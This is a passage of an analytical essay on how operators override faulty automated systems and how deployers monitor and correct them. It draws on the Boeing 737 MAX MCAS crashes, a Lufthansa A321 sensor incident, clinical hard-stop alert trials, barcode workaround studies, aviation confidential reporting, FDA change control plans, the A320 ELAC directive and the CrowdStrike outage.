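Some people at Boeing had seen the possibility. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes an engineer who wrote in June 2016 that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up "in a large mistrim", but who did not consider this a safety issue. Airline pilots could not assess the risk themselves because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

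Another crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They switched off the electric trim, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report. The override could work, at least for a crew that used it before the aircraft was badly out of trim and going too fast.

### The emergency procedure of November 2018

The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), issued on 7 November, gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. If the stabiliser moved without a command and any of nine listed signs of a faulty sensor appeared, the crew had to follow an existing procedure called Runaway Stabilizer:

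1. Disengage the autopilot, and control the nose with the column and the electric trim.
2. If relaxing the column makes the trim move, set the two stabiliser trim switches to CUTOUT.
3. If the movement continues, hold the trim wheel still and trim by hand.

The crew then had to leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. A note added that they could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches to CUTOUT. This was probably the directive's most important advice, because the switches stopped further movement but did not reverse what had already happened. But the note only said that crews could do this, and it did not warn them that the wheel might be too heavy to turn at high speed.

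The fault was harder to recognize than the list suggests. A bad sensor could set off several of the signs at once, including a stall warning that shakes the column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Neither the directive nor Boeing's bulletin of the day before named MCAS, so pilots had little explanation of what caused these symptoms. The listed sign that pointed most directly to the faulty part, an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but had postponed the repair until 2020, and it did not tell airlines before the Lion Air crash. Boeing maintained that the lack of a working alert did not reduce safety.

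Pilots also had little time to respond. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that they would need only four seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation. The NTSB later objected that this assumption ignored the effect of so many simultaneous warnings. The House Committee cites a 2016 dissertation which found that pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled. One of Boeing's own test pilots had responded so slowly in a simulator that a real aircraft would have been lost.

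### Why the Ethiopian crew could not trim by hand

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Ethiopia's transport minister said when presenting the final report that the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off and triggered MCAS, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022).

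The crew recognised the problem and set the switches to CUTOUT. According to The Independent's report on the investigation, they then tried to trim by hand but could not because the aircraft was flying very fast. They restored electric power to try the switches on the column instead. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 575 mph, six minutes after take-off.

The wheel was hard to turn partly because MCAS had trimmed the stabiliser nose-down while the pilots were pulling back on the column to compensate. The elevators and the stabiliser were working against each other, which put a heavy load on the mechanism that the wheel had to move. Speed added to the load, since air loads rise with the square of speed and roughly double when an aircraft flies 40% faster. The crew could have eased the load by slowing down or by relaxing their pull on the column, but relaxing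 it would have let the nose drop when they had little height to lose.

The crew also could not switch off MCAS alone and keep the electric trim. On earlier 737s, the two cutout switches had separate functions, but on the MAX either one removed all electric control of the stabiliser, according to the Wikipedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. The override therefore stopped the fault but also removed the best tool for correcting its effects. When the crew wanted electric trim back, they had to accept the fault as well.

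Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Aviation Week quotes the NTSB as saying that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. France's BEA, in a press release (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first activated.

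The NTSB may well be right that a crew who controlled their speed and trimmed electrically before using the switches would have survived, but that is a demanding standard for an override. Regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training, and the first officer had 361 hours of flying experience. If a procedure works only when a startled crew follows its steps in an order that is suggested but not required, many crews will fail.

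### The FAA's estimate

In a risk analysis dated 3 December 2018, the FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to the MCAS fault in the 737 Max. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99 would have to react within ten seconds. Even if only one crew in 100 failed, the FAA calculated that without a software repair the fault would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The calculation covered 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years, so it implied one crash roughly every two years.

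The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to finish the repair by July 2019. That decision looks less reckless when the expected number of crashes is scaled to that short period and to the fleet, which had only 387 aircraft in service by March 2019. However, the decision depended almost entirely on the assumption that 99% of crews would respond correctly, since the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail.

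| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over 30 years | Crashes expected from 7 November 2018 to 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 770 | 0.7 |

The last column is calculated as if the risk were spread evenly over all aircraft and all 387 flew throughout the period, which slightly overstates the risk. If 1% of crews failed, as the FAA assumed, the chance of a crash in those four months was about one in 70. If half failed, it was about even. One crash isn't enough to establish the true failure rate, and the FAA may also have underestimated how often sensors fail. But the crash fits a crew failure rate of 50% far better than one of 1%.

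When the House Committee asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, about relying on pilots to prevent a catastrophe, he replied that cockpit designers count on the crew to handle certain tasks. That is true of every airliner, and it is reasonable when somebody has tested whether pilots can do them. The FAA based its 99% figure on judgement, although Boeing's simulator test had already produced a failure. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared that test with the FAA.

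After regulators grounded the aircraft, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the 2018 directive and required new flight control software as well as revised crew procedures.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

A crew in Europe had faced a similar fault four years earlier and survived. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao in northern Spain. The German accident investigators' interim report, BFU (2015), describes what happened.

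The A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its computers reject any sensor that differs too much from the average of all three. This protects well against one bad sensor. But about eight minutes after take-off, two of them froze at around 4.5 degrees. If the third correctly showed 1.5 degrees, the average would be 3.5, and the correct sensor would be twice as far from it as the frozen ones. The computers did reject the third sensor, the only one working.

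The frozen readings were harmless at first. The Airbus has a protection that lowers the nose when the angle of attack exceeds a limit, which falls as the aircraft speeds up. As the aircraft climbed and accelerated, the limit dropped to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection immediately pushed the nose down. He pulled the sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, which stopped the descent at 27,000 feet.

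The crew had regained control of the flight path but had not removed the fault. The commander had to keep pulling the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew searched their handbook, found no procedure for the situation, and reset two computers without effect. They then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground.

The technicians first suggested switching off the third air-data unit, which processed the readings of the only good sensor. The crew tried it, nothing changed, and they switched the unit back on. Later the technicians rechecked the readings, realised that the first two sensors might be frozen, and suggested switching off the first two units, or perhaps only the second. At 8:59, about 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the second unit. The computers had already rejected the third unit, so they switched to a simpler mode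 called Alternate Law, in which the faulty protection no longer operated. The commander could stop pulling, and the autopilot worked again.

This override met the third and fourth conditions better than Boeing's. It removed the faulty input while leaving the pilots with powered controls and trim. Alternate Law lacks some protections, including the one that had malfunctioned, so the crew had to take more care not to stall. But Airbus had designed that mode as a fallback for other failures, and the crew used the remaining flight time to get used to it before landing.

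The crew took nearly an hour to find the override, and one of the steps on the way was wrong. If the aircraft had been near the ground, the override would have come too late. Full back stick gave the crew the time to find it, but the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) quotes a warning from European regulators that, in the worst case, even full back stick cannot stop the descent.

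### From improvisation to procedure

Airbus issued a procedure on 8 December 2014, 33 days after the flight. The European regulator EASA made it mandatory the next day, with effect from 11 December, in a directive that lists every model in the A320 family (EASA, 2014). If the nose keeps dropping and full back stick can't stop it, the crew must immediately switch off two of the three air-data units.

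The procedure also gives crews two signs to look for before a descent begins. Coloured strips beside the speed display show the limits at which the protection acts. If the red strip completely covers the black-and-amber one in steady level flight, or if the black-and-amber strip jumps by more than 30 knots during certain manoeuvres, the crew must switch the units off. The Lufthansa commander had noticed one of these strips rising unusually fast but had no way of knowing what it meant, and the new procedure lets other pilots recognise what he saw as a warning.

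However, the step wasn't entirely new. Airbus' *Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0 AOA Blocked* (2012) had already told crews to switch off two air-data units if their sensors became blocked, but it applied only to A320-family aircraft with certain modifications, which Airbus believed were the ones at risk. The manufacturer therefore knew of the failure and a remedy almost two years before the Lufthansa flight. The Lufthansa technicians may have worked out the step themselves or remembered the earlier procedure; the BFU does not say which.

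An official override can also outlive its purpose. Airbus later fitted improved software and sensors that made the procedure unnecessary on the modified aircraft, but nobody had clearly required airlines to delete it from the manuals. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2019-0309* (2019) ordered its removal for modified aircraft, because applying it wrongly could increase the crew's workload and reduce their control. Similarly, the ward's exception for patients on beta-blockers should end once the vendor has corrected the score, or nurses will keep sending the emergency team to patients who don't need it.

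### Preparing the fallback state

The Lufthansa crew were lucky that a tested fallback already existed. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that cities prepare fallbacks for automated power grids, heating and traffic lights. Engineers would test each fallback before the system goes into service, and an override could switch the system only to one of these.

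He also limits how long an override can last. A duty engineer could stop an algorithm for up to four hours if there was immediate danger, a municipal controller could stop it for three days, and a civic board could stop it for 30 days. An override would begin when a measure such as pedestrians' waiting time or the gap in power cuts between two groups crossed an agreed threshold.

Mushkani tested the idea only in computer simulations with synthetic data. No city used it and no resident pressed a button.

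| Simulated system | Without override | With override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts: rate for protected customers relative to others | 5.61 times | 0.69 times | Others lose 62 MWh instead of 27 |
| Heating: hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 | 77 kWh, or 1.1% more energy |
| Traffic: median pedestrian wait | 90 seconds | 56 seconds | Mean vehicle delay rises from 48 to 54 seconds |

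Mushkani describes the efficiency losses as limited, which is clearly right in the heating case. In the power case he held the total shortfall constant, so the override could only move the cuts from one group to another. Customers without medical or accessibility needs lost more than twice as much electricity as before. That may be fair, because a power cut can be dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment, but the added loss is substantial.

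The simulations mostly show that a well-chosen fallback does what its designers intended. Mushkani proves that his power fallback keeps the gap between groups below a cap, but the proof assumes that the fallback enforces the cap at every step. The simulated overrides took effect whenever a threshold was crossed, while real ones depend on somebody noticing the problem, getting a decision and operating the controls, steps that failed or took too long on the two aircraft. Mushkani treats the figures as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any city, and names strategic misuse of overrides as a problem for real deployments.

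### Hard stops and soft stops

Deployers sometimes make an override difficult on purpose. A *hard stop* blocks the operator completely, while a *soft stop* lets the operator continue, usually after confirming the action or giving a reason. Hospitals use both in the software doctors use to order drugs, and have tested them in randomised trials.

Strom and colleagues (2010) studied a near-hard stop in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to an alert that blocked almost every attempt to order the two drugs together. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did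 not reorder the drug that triggered the alert within ten minutes of seeing it.

Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group (57%), compared with 20 of 148 in the control group (14%), a very large effect for a software change. But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial ended early because of those delays.

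At the control group's rate, clinicians would have responded successfully to about 26 of the 194 alerts. The near-hard stop therefore prevented about 85 reorders and delayed treatment for four patients, or one patient for every 21 reorders prevented. The trial did not measure the figures needed to judge whether this was worthwhile. If one in 50 of those combinations would have caused a serious bleed (an invented rate), the alert would have prevented fewer than two bleeds. That would still have been worthwhile if the delays did little harm, but not if they were as dangerous to the patients as bleeding.

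Halting the trial was reasonable because the researchers had found that the intervention was harming patients, but that doesn't mean the hospitals should have abandoned the block. The delays occurred because the block failed the second condition, since getting past the alert took too long for patients who could not wait. An exception for urgent cases, available on the same screen, might have kept most of the benefit.

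A softer stop may not change what clinicians do. In another trial published in 2010, Strom's team tested an alert that clinicians could get past by responding to it. The alert warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, and the control group received an ordinary commercial warning. Clinicians heeded 25% of the new alerts and 28% of the ordinary ones, so requiring a response apparently achieved nothing. Because the two trials concerned different drugs, they do not directly compare hard and soft stops.

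*Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Powers and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies. It defined a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action or requires a third person to lift the block. Most of the studies that measured clinicians' actions found an improvement, and the few direct comparisons mostly favoured hard stops over soft stops, which clinicians can override themselves. But some studies reported delays and workarounds, and far fewer measured patients' health than clinicians' actions. The review is evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do, which is useful only if the rule behind the stop is right.

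A later trial suggests that a soft stop can work if it gives a specific reason. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024), Gohil and colleagues randomised 59 American hospitals. When a doctor ordered a powerful broad-spectrum antibiotic for a patient at low risk of a resistant infection, the software showed the patient's estimated risk and recommended a standard drug. Doctors could still order the powerful one. Use of such antibiotics fell by 28% compared with the control hospitals, without more transfers to intensive care. The hospitals also gave doctors training and feedback, so the fall cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. Still, an estimate for the individual patient gives doctors something to weigh against their own judgement, which a general warning about a drug does not.

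The choice between a hard stop and a soft stop should depend on how often the rule will be wrong and how quickly an operator can get past it. A hard stop suits an action that is almost never right. Where legitimate exceptions are more common, as with warfarin and the antibiotic, the deployer needs either a soft stop with a good explanation or a hard stop that someone can lift within minutes. A hard stop that encodes a known fault is the worst case, because it prevents people who have noticed the fault from avoiding it.

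### Workarounds

Operators who cannot use the official route often find another. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software checks that the two match. The researchers watched nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, sat in on meetings and analysed records of overrides.

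Researchers identified 15 types of workaround to the barcode checks that match drugs to patients. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, equipment carts or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round on one cart. The software would then record a correct match even if the nurse gave the drug to the wrong person.

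The nurses usually had a practical reason. The researchers found 31 types of cause, including torn or smudged labels, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, flat batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. When a patient is in pain and the scanner doesn't work, the nurse has to choose between delaying the drug and bypassing the check. The official override didn't remove that pressure, although nurses used it often, for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded.

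The study shows how workarounds arise, but not how often each one occurs or how many patients they harm. It also doesn't show that hospitals would be safer without barcodes. Even a check that nurses sometimes avoid may catch many errors, just as TCAS prevented collisions even though some pilots disobeyed it.

The crucial difference between an override and a workaround is the evidence each leaves. An override records that the nurse did not scan the wristband. Scanning a barcode on a doorframe records a successful scan, so the hospital cannot see that the nurse deviated or that the wristband was unreadable. If a manager responds to the 10.3% by making the override harder to use, the figure may fall because nurses have stopped deviating or because more of them are scanning barcodes placed elsewhere, and the manager could not tell which from the figure alone.

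So closing an official route does not stop operators from deviating if the cause remains. It can leave them with a less safe method and hide their reasons for using it. The hospital would do better to repair the scanners, replace the wristbands, and keep the override easy enough that a nurse with a genuine problem will use it. On the hypothetical ward, a nurse who is allowed to call the team at 55 and record "beta-blocker" as the reason leaves evidence of the fault, which entering a false temperature would hide.

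## Monitoring deviations and correcting the setting

Override records can provide the first sign of a fault and much of the evidence about its cause, if someone collects and compares them. One nurse's call at a score of 55 proves very little about the score, but if nurses at eight hospitals record "beta-blocker" as their reason in the same month, the vendor has good grounds to investigate.

### What to record

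An entry needs at least five items.

| Item | Entry on the hypothetical ward | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Patient on beta-blockers, pale and sweating | Find out what the affected patients have in common |
| System version | Model 4.2, alarm at 70 | See whether an update introduced the fault |
| Output | Score of 55 | Compare the system's advice with what the nurse did |
| Reason | "Beta-blocker is keeping the pulse down" | Separate a suspected fault from a broken sensor |
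| Outcome | The team found shock and treated it | Judge whether the call was justified |

The hospital also has to count the cases in which nobody overrode the score, so that it can calculate the override rate. Staff can easily forget to record the model's version, which matters because a vendor can replace the model overnight. In the December 2024 edition of its guidance on planned updates to AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different updates.

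Software can do some of the recording. Herrmann suggests that a system should stay active in the background while a user intervenes, log what the user does, and prompt the user to say what change would have made its output acceptable. A vendor could also retrain the model on these records, but that would be risky if the overrides were mostly mistakes. A model trained on the bail judges' overrides, for example, would have learned to repeat their errors. Herrmann suggests that a human expert could approve such changes first, which is a sensible precaution.

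### Counting overrides

Suppose nurses normally override the score in 4% of cases, and a fault raises the rate to 12%. One hospital has 25 cases in a month and records three overrides, when it would expect one. The chance of three or more overrides without any fault is

1 − 0.96²⁵ − (25 × 0.04 × 0.96²⁴) − (300 × 0.04² × 0.96²³) ≈ 0.08

A manager who investigated every time this happened would find nothing about one month in 13, even if the score worked perfectly.

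Now suppose eight hospitals each have 25 cases and three overrides. Together they have 24 overrides in 200 cases, when the expected number is eight. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, so the total is nearly six standard deviations too high. The exact probability of 24 or more overrides is about one in 500,000. No hospital could have established this alone, because three overrides in 25 cases is unremarkable.

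The calculation treats every case as independent, but nurses on one ward may copy each other, or one sceptical colleague may account for all three overrides. With a correlation of 0.05 between cases at the same hospital, the standard deviation rises to about 4.1 and the excess falls to 3.9 standard deviations, which is still strong evidence that something has changed.

A fault that affects only some patients is harder to find. The number of cases needed before the expected excess reaches three standard deviations is roughly

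cases needed = 9 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / (increase in rate)²

where *p* is the normal override rate. For a rise from 4% to 12%, the answer is 54. If the rise affects only the one patient in 20 who takes beta-blockers, the overall rate goes from 4% to just 4.4%, and the hospitals need 21,600 cases. But if the record lists medicines, an analyst can look at patients on beta-blockers separately. She then needs 54 of them, or about 1,080 patients in all.

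An analyst who searches enough groups will eventually find a high rate by chance. If she examines 100 groups, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding her cut-off even when the system is sound, she has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false lead. She should check a pattern found this way against new cases before concluding that the score is at fault.

### What a ban hides

If the hospital forbids calls below 70 and every nurse complies, it records no overrides before or after the fault. It then has to detect the fault from the harm, which takes much longer. In the earlier estimate of delay, one in 1,000 of the affected patients died because help came late. If 5% of such patients die anyway (another invented figure), the fault raises their death rate to 5.1%. Detecting that increase at the same three-standard-deviation threshold would take about 430,000 patients, or more than 23 years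 at a total of 50 patients a day across 200 hospitals. A careful review of individual deaths could find the fault much sooner, but only if a reviewer thought to question the score.

A deployer with good reasons to ban overrides can still collect some of the evidence they would provide by letting operators record disagreement without acting on it. A nurse, for example, could press a button meaning "I would have called the team". Her entry would show what happens when nobody overrides the score. A successful override hides this, because the team treats the patient before anyone can see whether the patient would have collapsed. A hospital can't leave patients in danger to collect better data, so the button should also alert someone who is allowed to call the team. Monitoring equipment can supply evidence under a ban too, as it did in the programmes that looked for TCAS reversals.

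### When the override rate misleads

Even a large increase in overrides doesn't prove that the setting is faulty. Many overrides are needless, and the rate may rise because a ward has hired inexperienced staff or nurses have read an alarming news story about the product. Other equipment may also be at fault, like the unreadable wristbands that caused some of the barcode workarounds.

A low override rate is even harder to interpret, because workarounds don't count towards it, a nurse who fears blame may leave no record, and a target like the one reported at naviHealth discourages staff from disagreeing. Operators may also trust a faulty system, as Patriot's crews did. A deployer can check for all of these by having experienced staff review a random sample of cases that nobody overrode, preferably without showing them the system's output.

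Managers also have to keep the records separate from appraisals. Once an override count affects someone's pay or promotion, staff will adjust it to suit their managers, and it becomes less useful for finding faults. But a promise not to look at names may not reassure a nurse whose employer holds the records. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by sending the reports to a third party.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

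On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, therefore began receiving the reports in 1976. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, also accepts reports from controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

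People give their names when they report so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the name, and add the account to a public database. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. Under its own rules, the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots also have a reason to report their violations within ten days, because doing so usually spares them a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

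This protection excludes deliberate violations, which leaves an important gap for operators of faulty systems. A pilot who misheard an altitude is covered, but one who knowingly departed from a mandated setting because she thought it was wrong may not be, unless an emergency made the deviation lawful. If a hospital copied the aviation rule word for word, it would protect the nurse who forgot to call the team at 75 but not the one who deliberately called at 55. To collect evidence about known or suspected faults, the hospital needs to give staff a right to deviate as well as a way to report confidentially.

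Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, since their number depends on how willing people are to write them. Automatic records are better for counting events, but voluntary reports are more useful for understanding why an event happened. Removing names from the reports may not be enough to protect nurses on a small ward, where everyone knows who was working on a given night. An outside body that combines reports from many hospitals can protect them better.

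### Who may suspend a setting

The people who find a fault need to know who can act on the evidence, and how much of it is enough. The hypothetical hospitals and their vendor could agree on a scheme such as this:

| Evidence | Who acts | What they do | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse doubts the score for one patient | The nurse | Calls the team and records why | One patient |
| Three overrides in 25 cases, with the same reason | The hospital's safety manager | Reviews the cases and reports them to the vendor | One hospital |
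| The same pattern at a second hospital | The vendor | Warns hospitals to let nurses call for patients on beta-blockers | All 200 hospitals |
| A confirmed cause | The vendor, with the regulator's approval if needed | Tests and installs a corrected version | All 200, in stages |

The second report is enough to justify a temporary exception, though not a permanent change to the model. Three overrides in 25 cases are about four times as likely if the true override rate is 12% as if it is 4%. If the vendor initially puts the probability of a fault in the score at 1%, one such report raises it to about 4%, two to 14%, and eight to above 99%. If leaving a real fault in place is nine times as bad as issuing a needless exception, then under the threshold rule the vendor should act once that probability reaches 10%. These figures assume that only a fault could raise the override rate to 12%, so the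 vendor should first rule out other obvious causes.

The evidence needed for a suspension also depends on what protection it would remove, so regulators needed a much stronger reason to switch off TCAS than Waymo needed to pause its cars around school hours. Sometimes the deployer must suspend use, for example when the AI Act requires it.

It also matters who has the power to suspend a setting. Waymo decided for itself whether its cars should stop, although stopping them would have meant losing fares. A regulator or safety committee with no revenue at stake is better placed to decide, at least when the deployer and the people at risk disagree. Whoever suspends a setting should also set a date for reviewing the decision.

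### Approving updates in advance

An American vendor that has found the cause may still have to wait for the FDA to approve its fix. A predetermined change control plan can remove that wait for changes the agency has already reviewed. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the current edition of the guidance on these plans, which the agency issued in August 2025.

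For each change on its list, the manufacturer explains in a *modification protocol* how it will collect data and retrain, test and install the model, and what results the model must achieve. The manufacturer also weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A change that is not on the list, or that does not follow the protocol, usually needs a new submission.

One of the FDA's examples in the December 2024 edition closely resembles the hypothetical score. An AI model analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer has a plan to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original. In the first scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions, so the manufacturer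 can release it. In the second, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this, because the plan did not cover prediction or say how to test it.

In another example, a manufacturer's plan lists a change to software that recommends ventilator settings, and the FDA has accepted that change. The manufacturer then has to test it against a different reference standard (the method of deciding the right answer) from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission.

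The ward's vendor could have planned for a correction without knowing about the beta-blocker problem. According to the December 2024 edition, a plan may include some new inputs to a model, such as the patient's age, and retraining for a group of patients on whom the manufacturer had too little data. A field for medicines might well qualify. But the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so it is unlikely to accept a plan to "correct any fault we find". These plans therefore help most with weaknesses that a vendor half expects, and the correction of an unforeseen fault still has to go through the ordinary process.

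A plan may also help find faults. Brown and Szewczyk say it should cover monitoring in real use, including changes in performance for particular groups of patients, and set criteria for returning to an earlier version. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA also asks how the manufacturer will check that alarms still work after an update, and whether users can decline the update.

Under a plan, a manufacturer may update a device differently for one hospital if it has described the local conditions that justify doing so. A hospital with a new heart unit could then have a different version of the score from its neighbours. This would suit its patients better, but a nurse who moved between hospitals could no longer assume that a score of 55 meant the same thing in both.

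The plan is itself a mandated procedure that binds the manufacturer. If the manufacturer departs from it, the device may legally become "adulterated" or "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. A manufacturer that discovers a flaw in its own testing protocol is therefore in much the same position as the nurse, because it knows a better way but has to ask first. The FDA has good reason to be strict, since its approval of the future changes depended on its review of how the manufacturer would test them. A separate FDA guidance on such plans for medical devices in general was still a draft in May 2026.

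### The A320 software order

The Airbus A320 order of November 2025 shows how quickly a central authority can correct a fault. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) links the order to a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark on 30 October, when the aircraft descended uncommanded for several seconds before the autopilot corrected the descent. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

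The problem was in the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. According to a working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, radiation can cause a "single event upset", an error in the computer's data. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) identifies the affected unit as the ELAC B L104 and reports that an uncommanded elevator movement could have pushed the aircraft beyond its structural limits.

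The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive on the day of Airbus's announcement, and it took effect the next day. Airlines had to make sure each aircraft had a serviceable ELAC before it flew again. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that operators of some 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend making the changes. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed them.

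The order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, whereas the deadline for European airlines to fix the TCAS reversal flaw came 188 months after the first working paper on it. The main difference was probably that a replacement already existed. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the trade publication FlightGlobal as saying that airlines had to replace the L104 software with an earlier version, L103+. One participant points out that the directive itself told them to replace or modify the computer. Engineers had already tested L103+ and airlines had flown with it, so nobody had to develop a new version.

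Another participant wondered how changing the software could solve a problem caused by radiation. Someone replied that newer code could in theory be more vulnerable than the code it replaced. Before ordering a return to the old version, EASA needed good evidence that that version lacked the weakness, but not a complete explanation.

Grounding was also a safe interim measure. It was costly for airlines and passengers, but it removed the risk of a dive until the work was done. Giving pilots a right to deviate would have done much less, because they couldn't tell when radiation was about to corrupt the computer's data, and the harm might already have happened by the time the nose dropped.

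But if the earlier software was safe, an update introduced the weakness through the same system of central design, certification and installation that later removed it from thousands of aircraft in a weekend.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 spread much faster. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can block attacks before they do damage. That morning it sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

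Many customers had tried to protect themselves from such an event. CrowdStrike let them run its program one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would encounter any new faults first. But the company also sent frequent content updates, small files listing the suspicious behaviour the program should look for. These went to every customer at once, whatever version they had chosen. The new file required the program to check 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they did not make the program examine the 21st item, and the tool that checked new files also had an error.

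The customers' right to delay failed because it covered only one of the two ways CrowdStrike could change the program's behaviour. The ward could have the same problem if the hospital insisted on approving each new model but let the vendor adjust the threshold remotely. A deployer that wants control over updates needs it for everything that can change the output.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Its central channel had delivered the fault in minutes, but most of the computers that had crashed could not download the correction through it because they crashed again while starting up. Technicians often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said that about 99% of installations of the affected type were running again.

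The company later began installing content updates in stages and let customers choose when and where to receive them. Delaying an update also delays its help in detecting new attacks. A hospital may reasonably want updates immediately on office laptops but several hours later on the computers its emergency department relies on.

### Testing a fix and installing it in stages

The hypothetical vendor can use the override records to test its fix. The corrected score should trigger an alarm for the patients whom nurses were right to worry about, without adding too many alarms for the rest. The vendor must not test the model on the cases used to retrain it, or the result will look better than it should. The FDA expects manufacturers to keep the two datasets separate. The vendor can then run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare their scores before nurses act on either.

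Some faults appear only in normal use, so the vendor might install the new version at four of the 200 hospitals and wait two weeks before installing it at the rest. In the earlier estimate, the beta-blocker fault caused one death every 20 days, so a two-week delay would lead to about 0.7 deaths. Suppose the new version has a one in 20 chance of containing a serious fault that would cause 30 deaths if all 200 hospitals installed it at once.

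| Method | Expected deaths from a new fault | Expected deaths from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 hospitals at once | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Four hospitals first, the rest after two weeks | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Staged installation is better here if the new fault shows up at the first four hospitals. The two methods break even when the chance of a serious new fault is about 2.3%. If nurses can already call for patients on beta-blockers, and this prevents half of the deaths, the break-even chance falls to about 1.2%. A temporary exception therefore saves lives directly and gives the vendor more time to test.

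The same comparison explains why regulators could order all the A320s changed at once. Going back to familiar software carried a fairly low risk of a new fault, and leaving the aircraft in service unchanged would have kept passengers exposed to the existing one. CrowdStrike, by contrast, was sending out new content, and a short trial on a small share of computers would have revealed the fault because it crashed them almost immediately.

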